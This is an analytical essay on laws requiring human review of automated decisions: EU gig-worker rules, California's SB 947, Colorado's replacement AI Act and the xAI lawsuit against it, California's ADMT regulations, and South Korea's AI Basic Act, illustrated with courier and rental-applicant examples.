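Only four of the 27 member states met the December deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The day before it expired, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

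About half of the other countries were debating bills, and France was still drafting one. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had recently had to ask the federal government for a draft. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Trade unions worry that some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws.

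The delay matters because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. Couriers in Italy can now invoke Italian law against their platforms, but couriers in France cannot sue theirs for breaching the Directive. French courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can, and couriers there keep their rights under the GDPR.

### Checking the software against its own data

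SB 947 allows the manager to corroborate the flag by checking the location data that produced it. The data show 95 minutes without movement, as the software calculated, so the manager can truthfully confirm the output and still dismiss someone for delays caused by a supermarket.

This kind of check can find calculation errors but not facts that nobody recorded. In an invented example, suppose that 100 of the company's flags are wrong, 15 because the software miscounted or confused two couriers and 85 because the couriers had a good reason to wait. A manager who rechecks the data perfectly will catch only the first 15. The manager could not catch more with extra time, training or resistance to automation bias, but might by calling the couriers.

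The notice could make matters worse, because it would tell the courier that a human had "corroborated" the output, which implies that two sources agreed when there was only one. A judge or union official reading it later could easily give the dismissal more credit than it deserved.

SmarterArticles makes a similar objection and compares the Act to Amazon's old system. In 2018, an Amazon lawyer wrote that the system automatically generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors", while the company said that supervisors could override it. According to the essay, this is close to what SB 947 now requires. The comparison is a little unfair, because an override stops a dismissal only if someone intervenes. Under SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on software cannot use its output until a person has confirmed it. But the essay is right that this person may have nothing new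 to consider.

The best defence of the Act is its rule against using "incomplete or misleading" output. The manager cannot know whether 95 minutes of idle time is misleading without finding out why the courier was idle, so a court could read the rule as requiring the manager at least to ask her. But the legislature deleted the words "independent investigation" and expressly allowed the use of the system's own data. An employer would argue that a court should not read the deleted words back into the Act.

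Employers may still do more than the Act requires. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The Act lists these only as possible sources, but an employer that must later prove its compliance has good reason to follow the cautious advice and keep a record.

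The Directive does not solve the problem at the moment of decision either. A human must take the decision, but Article 10 does not specify what that person has to look at. The Directive relies more on the written reasons and the review, in which the courier can supply the missing fact.

### Could workers check the system together?

A manager who reads a single flagged courier's file sees only that the courier was idle. Reading 200 files might show that most of the flagged couriers had been collecting from the same supermarket, which couriers who talk to each other would probably already know. Unlike the manager, workers' representatives therefore have a source of information other than the software.

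The Directive requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, it must prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. The representatives can consult an expert, whom the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Platforms must also let workers contact each other and their representatives privately through the app.

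Changing the system can help far more people than reviewing its decisions one at a time. In 2021, after sustained criticism, Amazon began averaging workers' idle time over a longer period, so any worker who had one bad day could benefit without a supervisor overriding the system. The courier's representatives could ask for the simpler change of not counting time spent waiting for orders.

But the platform still decides what to change, because "involvement" does not give representatives a veto. Two years is also a long time in a job that many people leave within months. Some couriers have no representatives, and representatives of self-employed couriers receive the evaluation's results but have no right to take part in it. Subcontracting can leave representatives at a different company from the one that runs the software. Bronowicka and Kocher describe subcontracting as a structural problem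 in German food delivery and support banning it, which would make platforms employ their riders directly. The Directive requires member states to give workers hired through intermediaries the same protection, but representatives elected at a subcontractor may have an employer that cannot change the limit on idle time.

Collective rights work better for faults that recur across many workers, which are the faults a manager checking the system's own data will miss. They do little for a courier who has just lost her job and needs someone to telephone the supermarket this week. The Directive partly connects collective rights to individual review by letting representatives request a review on a worker's behalf where national law allows it. Handling 30 such requests would give a union much better evidence for the next evaluation.

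California leaves collective oversight to bargaining. SB 947 does not apply where a union contract explicitly waives it, sets out pay and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The Act does not say how much protection is enough, so a weak union could give up the statutory rights and get little protection in return. Local governments worried instead that the clause would draw essential systems, such as those hospitals depend on, into contract negotiations.

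Uber and Lyft also preferred bargaining to SB 947. They pointed to a 2025 California law that lets drivers unionise while remaining contractors and requires negotiations over deactivations and appeals. They argued that such agreements can change as the technology does. This argument suited companies that wanted to avoid a statute, but it has some force because drivers, unlike legislators, know which flags are usually wrong. A strong union could also use its contract to restore the independent investigation that the legislature removed from SB 947, and to require the manager to hear the courier's explanation before deciding.

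## Colorado and California: human review of consequential decisions

California's SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. From 1 January 2027, broader rules in Colorado and California will apply to automated decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. Colorado's rules give people a right to human review after a decision goes against them, while California's apply only if no person was properly involved in the decision.

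Suppose a landlord uses software to score rental applicants. One applicant gets a low score because the software matched her to the eviction record of another woman with the same name. The leasing agent sees the score and rejects her. Her chances of finding out about the mistake and getting someone to review the decision depend on whether she lives in Colorado or California.

### How Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

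Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, dates from May 2024 and was the first state law of its kind, according to Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as software treating applicants worse because of their race. It also required risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general.

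Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had reservations about the law, warning that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" would make it harder to build a strong technology sector, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In 2025, legislators failed to agree on amendments and only postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. A working group began to develop a replacement in autumn 2025, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*.

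On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued to block the 2024 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises its constitutional claims. One was that the law would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. Another was that the law itself allowed discrimination, because it exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity or make up for past injustice.

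The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argued that companies would feel pressure to adjust their systems by race or sex until differences between groups disappeared, and that this would itself be discriminatory. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects this step to a December 2025 presidential order that set up a task force for AI litigation.

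No court has ruled on these arguments. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, and a judge ordered the suspension on 27 April. Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

### What the new law dropped and kept

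SB 26-189 repealed the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk programmes. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* describes these as among the old law's most controversial elements.

The new Act covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data to produce output, such as scores or rankings, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The output must "materially influence" the decision, which means that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The landlord's software does this even though the agent makes the final decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the landlord has four main duties towards the nurse:

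- Before using the score, it must tell applicants that it uses such software. A prominent public notice or link is enough.
- Within 30 days of refusing her, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell her how to find out more, including who developed the software and where the data came from.
- If she asks, it must explain how she can correct wrong data. She can correct the eviction record but not the score, because the right does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
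- If she asks, it must offer her meaningful human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The developer must give the landlord documentation on the software's intended uses and known limitations, with instructions for human review where applicable. Unlike Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Colorado's law does not require the developer to design the product for oversight. The developer could sell software that shows only a score, as long as a manual described the score's limits. Colorado is stricter about records, which developers and deployers must keep for at least three years, whereas a European deployer can delete its logs after six months.

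### What a reviewer must do

The 2024 law also provided for human review on appeal where technically feasible, but it did not define what the reviewer had to do. The new Act's definition has five elements.

The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The leasing agent would qualify only if he could accept a score of 41 himself.

The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The Act does not define this phrase, but it most naturally means the court record, the payslips or a former landlord's reference, rather than the software's summary of them. This requirement would help the nurse most, because the eviction file would probably show another woman's date of birth. It also goes further than SB 947, which lets a manager confirm a dismissal by checking the system's own data.

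The Act requires the reviewer to be trained in how to conduct the review. It sets no minimum amount of training, so an hour-long video might be enough.

In Colorado, the reviewer must not "default to the system output". The EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, while Colorado does not count a review as meaningful if the reviewer gives in to that bias. Colorado's rule is better, though automation bias is as hard to prove in a single case there as in the EU.

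Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data it is based on and the principal factors that produced it. This information does not include source code or trade secrets.

The Act does not require a different reviewer, so the agent who refused the nurse could review his own decision. Draft rules that Weiser's office published in August 2026 would at least have barred reviewers from using automated decision tools in the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

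### When review is commercially reasonable

The Act does not define "commercially reasonable" either. If the landlord refuses 400 people a year, a tenth of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, it would spend 20 hours a year on reviews. A landlord of this size could hardly call that unreasonable. Under the same assumptions, an employer whose software rejects 60,000 applicants would spend 3,000 hours on reviews, or nearly two full-time jobs. It could probably afford them, but it would have a better argument for refusing to do them. The limit therefore favours the organisations that leave the most decisions to software. The rights to human intervention in the GDPR and in UK law have no comparable limit.

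A landlord could also argue that it cannot keep an apartment empty while someone reviews a refusal. According to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), the August draft would have given deployers 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review, and would have required them to suspend the outcome in the meantime where possible. The draft also listed factors for deployers to consider when deciding whether a review was reasonable. Even if the apartment has been let, a landlord with 300 apartments can offer the nurse the next vacant one.

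### Who is exempt

The Act covers health care decisions but exempts most health care providers and health insurers that are subject to the federal health privacy law. These organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. They must provide more detailed information, including how to request human review where it applies, only when software determines whether a patient qualifies for financial help. Other insurers that are subject to Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms are automatically treated as complying with the Act in their insurance business. None of these organisations is exempt when hiring staff.

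The requirements are lighter for schools and lenders. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records and complaints, and lenders can add the required information to notices they must already send under federal law.

The exclusion for fraud prevention could matter more to the nurse. If the software had flagged her payslip as a forgery, the landlord might argue that the Act did not apply. Legislators included the exclusion because forgers can learn what to change from a detailed explanation. But software makes serious mistakes about fraud, and an honest applicant with an unusual payslip would have no right to a review under the Act.

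### One enforcer and a small budget

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. That is 40 times the penalty under SB 947. If the landlord sent no explanation to 50 people it had refused, it could owe $1 million if each case counted as a separate violation.

The company would more likely owe nothing for a first violation. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks the company can fix the problem, he must send it a notice of violation and can sue only if it has not fixed the problem within 60 days. He can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Act does not specify whether fixing the problem includes writing to the 50 people already refused. A landlord might therefore escape a penalty by only promising to send explanations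 in future, which would not help those 50 people.

The nurse cannot sue under the Act, but she keeps her rights under other laws, including discrimination law. In discrimination cases, the Act requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did, and a contract generally cannot make one pay for discrimination the other caused.

The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new work would take 40% of one full-time job. The department can also use its other consumer protection staff. Still, the law covers every landlord, employer and lender in the state that relies on such software, and this budget suggests legislators did not expect many investigations.

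### Does the lawsuit suspend the new law?

Accounts of the lawsuit differ on how much it suspends. The court order of 27 April, which the Clearinghouse reproduces, covers both SB 24-205 and any legislation enacted in the same session that replaces it, including SB 26-189. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports only that Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the original law over the summer, which might suggest that he can enforce SB 26-189 from January.

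Under the order, Weiser may not open an investigation into violations that occur before the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement, or in the 14 days after that ruling. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to file the request. If Weiser adopts the rules on 1 January, the last permitted day, the deadline will be 29 January. xAI had not filed by 16 November, when the Clearinghouse last updated its record of the case.

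Violations committed while the order pauses enforcement are "protected from penalties and investigation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), so Weiser could not pursue them after the ruling. The order also covers violations by parties other than xAI. If the nurse's landlord refuses her in January and never explains why, it will break the law but probably face no penalty. Because only the attorney general can enforce these duties, an order against him alone stops all enforcement.

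The order does not specify what happens if xAI files nothing. Weiser could presumably ask the court to lift the order. xAI may also need to rewrite its complaint, since the complaint mainly targeted the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which no longer exists. xAI could still argue that the remaining disclosure duties force companies to speak, but this would be a narrower case.

### The fight over the rules

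The Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a first draft on 11 August and a public comment period ending on 26 October. A revised draft followed on 6 October. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Davis Polk write that the Act takes effect in January provided the rules are complete by then, but the Act contains no such condition.

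The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have made the explanation useful to someone in the nurse's position. A landlord would have to give her the principal reasons, the score and the data behind it, not just say that she failed to meet its internal standards. A deployer that could not explain how its software had influenced a decision would be in breach, even if it said the software was too complex to understand.

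The US Chamber of Commerce responded to the October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). One of its main objections concerns the test for material influence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says that regulators had asked the public to choose between two tests, and that the choice would decide whether the Act covered some of the most common recruiting tools. The Chamber supports the test that the October draft adopted, but objects to the draft's presumption that a score materially influenced a decision if it was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it matched the outcome.

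The Chamber argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since it also covers an agent who would have refused the nurse anyway. The logic is right, but the landlord can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the agent independently reviewed substantial information. It makes sense to ask the landlord for this evidence because the nurse cannot know what the agent read. The landlord could easily produce it by having agents record a decision before they see the score.

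The Chamber would instead ask whether the agent understood the subject, independently reviewed the relevant information, and had the authority and ability to reject the result. This test would give some credit for having that authority and ability, even to an agent who never used them.

A consistently applied cut-off can also rebut the presumption. This is reasonable if the nurse earned less than a fixed minimum income and would have been refused whatever her score. But if a cut-off on the score itself also counted, such as refusing everyone below 60, the Act might not cover decisions that nobody had looked at, which would be a serious gap.

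The October draft requires deployers to name the sources of their data, such as a particular court or data broker. The Chamber would prefer categories, such as "public records", and points out that a large company may not know where its suppliers get their data. But a category would not help the nurse much. She needs to know which company holds the false eviction record, or the next landlord will receive it too. The Act also lists "sources" separately from "categories", which weakens the Chamber's claim that categories are enough. The Chamber's objection to the deadline is stronger. A landlord that does not hold the relevant data itself would have 15 days to list every third party that does, which could be difficult with a long chain of suppliers.

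The Chamber says that the Act requires only a trained human reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the Act's definition of human review also covers the primary evidence, bans defaulting to the system's output, and specifies the information the reviewer must have.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the tight schedule, and the Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. Weiser's office replied that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but as the Chamber says, this statement is not binding. The complaint about the schedule is fair for the detailed rules, which may appear only days before companies must follow them. But companies have known the main duties since May, and the court order already gives them some of the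 grace period they want.

Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which commented with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the proposed rules a positive step. But its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". A landlord could do so if it could rebut the presumption just by asserting that its agent had reviewed the file independently.

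### California's narrower test

California's regulations, which add detail to the state's consumer privacy law, apply to businesses that have more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's Act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

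If the nurse's landlord charges $2,000 a month per apartment, its 300 apartments bring in $7.2 million a year. The same landlord in California would need nearly 1,200 apartments to reach the revenue threshold, so it would be exempt unless it met one of the other two conditions.

California also covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis. An agent who only glances at a score before clicking "refuse" does not meet these requirements. The industry association CCIA (2026) complains that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's.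 This is correct, but the lower threshold also gives Colorado's landlords less to gain from overstating what their agents do.

In California, a covered business must either let people opt out of an automated decision before it is made or let them appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn it. Most landlords will probably choose the appeal, because it costs money only when someone complains, while an opt-out requires a second way of assessing applicants. An employer doesn't have to offer either for software it uses solely to assess whether applicants can do a job, provided that the software works for this purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Many CV-screening tools could qualify for this exception.

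### One refusal in two states

Suppose that the nurse applies in California to a company with 5,000 apartments, so that the regulations can apply.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only glances at the score | The Act applies | The regulations apply |
| The agent also reads her payslips and references, but the score still affects the decision | The Act applies | The regulations do not apply |
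| Before the decision | A notice that the landlord uses such software | A fuller notice, including how the software works and any right to opt out |
| After the refusal | An explanation within 30 days, without her having to ask | Information about the decision if she asks |
| The false eviction record | A right to correct it | No correction right in these regulations, but a general one in the privacy law |
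| Human review | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable | An opt-out beforehand or an appeal afterwards |

Colorado's approach suits the nurse better because it gives her more protection after the decision, whereas California's gives her more before it. She has no reason to opt out of the software until she knows that it has made a mistake, and in California she would have to suspect a problem and ask for the information.

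The second row of the table shows another weakness in the Californian rules. If an agent reads the applicant's whole file but believes the false eviction record, the agent still counts as involved in the decision, so the applicant loses the right to appeal under the regulations. The mistake is the same in both cases, and a careful agent is no better able to notice it if the screen shows only "prior eviction".

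If a company accepts a rental applicant but demands a double deposit because of her score, California's regulations do not apply, since they cover only whether the company provides or denies the housing. Colorado's Act also covers worse terms if they are likely to seriously limit or delay her access to a home.

Neither state's rules are likely to get her this apartment. In Colorado, the landlord could wait 30 days before explaining the refusal and, under the August draft, would then have 45 days to complete a review. Unless the landlord suspended the refusal, someone else could have been living there for two months by the time the landlord admitted the mistake. The main benefit would be a corrected record before her next application.

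### What the repeal shows

The lawsuit against the 2024 law probably helped those who wanted a narrower one and made further delay less attractive, but it was not the only reason for replacing the law. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit only a week before legislators introduced the replacement, and the working group had started months earlier. The governor and attorney general had doubts of their own, and the 30 June start date gave legislators a deadline in any case. The nearly unanimous votes also suggest that few legislators still wanted to defend the old law.

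Narrowing the law did not end the pressure on Colorado. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a Trump administration proposal in July singled out the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state had repealed it. xAI's lawsuit remains open, and business groups are now contesting the rules for the replacement law. A state that weakens its law to avoid a conflict may therefore still face one.

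There is still a good case that the new law is more workable. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents it as a shift of attention from the technology to its outcomes. A small landlord that rents its software can't easily know what "reasonable care" against discrimination requires, but it can send an explanation within 30 days. A breach is also easier to prove, because it's easy to check whether the explanation arrived. The nurse can use an explanation to find the false eviction record, whereas she would never have seen an impact assessment in the landlord's files. She also benefits more from a law that takes effect than from a stricter one that legislators keep postponing.

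Individual reviews, like a manager's check of one courier's file, do not reveal patterns, which weakens this case. If the software often mixed up people who have common Hispanic surnames, each of them could get their own record corrected, but a yearly impact assessment might have found the pattern. NetChoice, an industry group that applauded xAI's lawsuit, attacked the old law's "vague and amorphous mandates". That criticism applies much more to the duty of care than to the assessments, which were a concrete task with a yearly deadline. Legislators could have dropped the duty of care and kept the assessments, which would have given the attorney general documents to request.

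## South Korea's AI Basic Act: a duty with deferred fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act has required human supervision of some AI systems since 22 January 2026, nearly two years before the EU's rules for hiring tools begin. But the government has put off investigations and fines for at least the first year, and the ministry in charge reads the Act so narrowly that the requirement currently applies to very few systems.

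### What counts as high-impact AI

The Act's nearest equivalent to the EU's high-risk class is "high-impact AI". Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's account of the draft guideline, describes a two-step test. First, the system's use must fall within a listed area, such as energy, transport, health care, policing, schools, public services, hiring or lending. Second, the system must be likely to significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The second step also takes account of the system's benefits and "social acceptability", so companies have some room to argue that a risky system does not qualify.

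Companies classify their own systems before launch. A company that is unsure can send the Ministry of Science and ICT a description of its service and ask for a ruling. The minister can consult an expert committee. Under the draft decree of November 2025, the ministry had 30 days to reply, according to The Asia Business Daily. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the guidelines are not binding and that courts would ultimately settle disputes.

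### When a person makes the final decision

The Act covers AI used for judgements that significantly affect people's rights, "such as hiring and loan review", and does not require the process to be fully automated. The ministry's guideline is narrower. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, finds that it largely excludes systems that affect people's rights if a person takes part in each decision. The main uses that remain are:

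| Area | What the guideline still treats as high-impact |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Fully automated hiring |
| Lending | Certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
| Public services | Deciding eligibility, rank or charges in certain fully automated services |
| Health care | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene, and the highest-risk class of medical devices |
| Policing | Certain uses of biometric data for investigations or arrests |
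| Schools | Level tests, student records and exams |
| Energy and water | Fully automated supply, and certain nuclear facilities |
| Transport | Cars that drive themselves at Level 4 or above, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, and certain traffic systems |

A CV-screening tool that sends rejections by itself is therefore high-impact, but the same tool is probably not if a recruiter approves each rejection. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the guideline gives companies an incentive to add a human reviewer, as a ban on solely automated decisions does. Lending is a partial exception, since a loan review can apparently be high-impact even if an officer signs it.

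The ministry's approach has some logic, because a system that nobody checks needs supervision most. But it relies on people to catch errors, and experiments show that they often miss them. It also creates a legal risk for companies. A court could find that the Act doesn't limit high-impact AI to fully automated systems, and hold that a tool was high-impact even though a recruiter was involved.

The enforcement decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. Park reports that, according to the ministry, few systems other than Level 4 self-driving cars currently qualify as high-impact and the rules are aimed at future risks. Since the exemptions cover those cars too, the supervision duty may currently apply in full to almost no one.

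### The five duties and the named supervisor

Under Article 34, a company that provides high-impact AI must:

- run a risk management plan;
- prepare to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as this is technically feasible;
- run a plan to protect users;
- assign people to manage and supervise the system;
- keep documents that prove it has done all this.

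The ministry sets out the details in a notice, but under the Act it can only "recommend" that companies follow them. The ministry's guideline on the duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, includes a self-assessment checklist and a worked example for hiring.

Park's summary of that guideline divides human supervision into two stages. During development, the company decides when and how people should intervene. It also builds in error detection and a "kill switch" to interrupt the system. Once the system is in use, the company inspects it regularly and trains the people involved. For an automatic CV-screening tool, the company could decide that a person must step in whenever the rejection rate for a vacancy suddenly doubles, and that the kill switch must also hold back unsent rejections.

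Park criticises the guideline for prescribing the same broad procedures for every use. He thinks a person should take part in each decision when a system affects people's rights, but that when a system affects physical safety, someone need only watch it and act in an emergency. This distinction is sensible, but the ministry's classification makes it hard to apply to hiring. If a recruiter took part in each decision, the tool would no longer count as high-impact, so in practice the duty can require only that someone watch an automatic process.

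The decree's most unusual requirement is public disclosure. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, the company must publish the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system, on its website or at its premises. It must also publish the main points of its risk, explanation and user protection plans, leaving out trade secrets. The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to publish an overseer's name. Publishing names makes it harder for a company to invent a supervisor and easier for people to contact one, but it also makes it easier to blame supervisors for faults they had no power to prevent.

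Companies must keep their documents for five years, ten times the EU's minimum for a deployer's logs. But these documents cover the measures a company took and would not necessarily include time stamps showing how long someone spent on a case.

### A supervisor at the wrong company

The duties fall on "AI business operators", a term that covers companies that develop and provide AI and companies that offer products or services using someone else's AI. Shin & Kim call the second group "deployers", but the law firm Cooley warns that neither group corresponds to the EU's providers or deployers. The difference matters because the ministry's guideline excludes most organisations that only use AI in their own work.

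Park illustrates this with a developer of hiring software, a startup that resells it, a company that uses it to recruit, and a job applicant. In the EU, the developer and the recruiting company would have the main duties, and the applicant would be protected. In Korea, the developer and the startup have the duties, and the recruiting company is the "user" they must protect. According to Digital Today, the ministry says users are exempt because they only use products and services that others provide.

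So if a bank bought the CV-screening tool, the supervisor whose name appears on a website would work for the software company or the reseller. That person could switch the tool off but could not reinstate an applicant the bank had already rejected. The applicant would also have trouble finding the supervisor, because the Act entitles only the user, which is the bank, to be told that the tool is high-impact.

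Park objects that developers usually have no practical way to intervene in how their customers use a system. Resellers, often startups, may have to supervise, for customers with far more bargaining power, software they did not build. In October 2025, the technology trade association CCIA (2025) had already asked the ministry to separate developers' duties from those of the companies that put AI into use.

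The guideline partly makes up for this by recommending that companies also consider people affected by a system and ask for their opinions every three or six months. Park points out that the Act provides no basis for this recommendation. The Act mentions affected people's rights only in Article 35, under which companies must "endeavor" to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, with no penalty if they don't. A separate law will require public bodies that use AI to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027.

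### Orders before fines

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, roughly the most Colorado can fine a company for a single violation. According to Cooley, a company can be fined for failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea where a foreign company needs one, defying the ministry's orders, or refusing an inspection. Cooley does not list failing to assign a human supervisor. The ministry would first have to order the company to assign one, and could fine it only if it disobeyed. A company that complied promptly would not be fined, even if it had gone a year without any human supervision.

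The orders could be more serious than the fines, because the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. A software company whose product was suspended for a month would probably lose far more than 30 million won.

The ministry is not using most of these powers during a grace period of at least one year. It will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. According to Shin & Kim, the grace period also covers corrective orders. If a hiring tool rejected every woman, that might count as a human rights violation, but one applicant's unexplained rejection almost certainly would not.

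### One ministry for promotion and regulation

The Ministry of Science and ICT both supports the AI industry and enforces the Act against it. Most of the Act promotes the industry, for example by supporting research, data centres and small businesses. Park, a law professor who sits on the president's AI strategy committee, writes that ministry officials have informally implied that promotion was their main aim and that they included regulation to win over activist groups and progressive legislators. Park is not a neutral observer, because he advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU, but his criticism of the ministry is more credible because it funded his research.

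Park also argues that the ministry chose one law for all industries partly to gain authority over a field that other ministries wanted. The office in charge of AI came from the former telecommunications ministry, which may help explain why the Act protects "users", as telecoms law does, and largely leaves out everyone else an AI system affects.

In April 2025, a legislator proposed postponing the Act for three years, but the bill did not win enough support in committee, and the National Human Rights Commission urged caution about any delay. The ministry then introduced a grace period, deferring enforcement on its own authority. The EU's delay, by contrast, needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

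The practical case for a single ministry is that it knows the technology and runs a help desk where companies can ask how the rules apply to them. This supports having the ministry advise companies much more strongly than it supports letting the ministry decide when to punish them.

### "All roar, no bite"

Min, a privacy lawyer, argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the government deliberately made the law's regulatory side symbolic. Writing about the draft decree of September 2025, Min cites ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry could also have added new uses to the high-impact list by decree but chose not to. Min expects meaningful oversight to come from the country's data protection law, which has a stronger enforcement agency.

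Park's claim that the ministry wanted more power is consistent with this, because a ministry can take charge of a field to keep others out and then regulate it lightly. The ministry narrowed the Act after a year of industry pressure and a wider turn against strict AI rules abroad, so Min's evidence does not prove that the government always intended a weak law, though the intention makes little difference to someone rejected by software.

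In a press release that Park quotes, the ministry said the Act follows the principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and keeps duties and sanctions to a minimum. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, calls the regime flexible but "increasingly concrete". A minimal law can be a reasonable first step, especially when nobody yet knows how to test human supervision. But the ministry will learn little about what works if its rules cover few systems and it investigates almost none.

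Civil society groups wanted rules closer to the EU's, including bans on some uses of AI, but the Act contains no such bans. During the debate over the decree, they called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would hinder competitiveness (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*, 2025). Civil society groups had won one earlier dispute, when legislators removed a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later.

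Industry's complaints about uncertainty are more convincing than its complaints about the weight of the duties. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, criticises the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee said in November that it was still unclear who had which duties, and that victims lacked adequate procedures for redress when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident. The ministry caused part of this uncertainty by narrowing the Act through guidelines when it could have sought an amendment. It can change the guidelines, and a court can disregard them.

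### Amendments and a second deferral

The president's AI strategy committee has told the ministry to work on such an amendment. The committee wants the Act to protect "affected persons" instead of "users" and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. This would extend the Act's protection to job applicants, but it might not strengthen human oversight. Park proposes removing duties such as real-time human oversight from the Act and leaving them to the laws of each sector. The Act would still require oversight functions to be built into safety-critical systems. Job applicants would then depend on employment law for any human oversight requirement.

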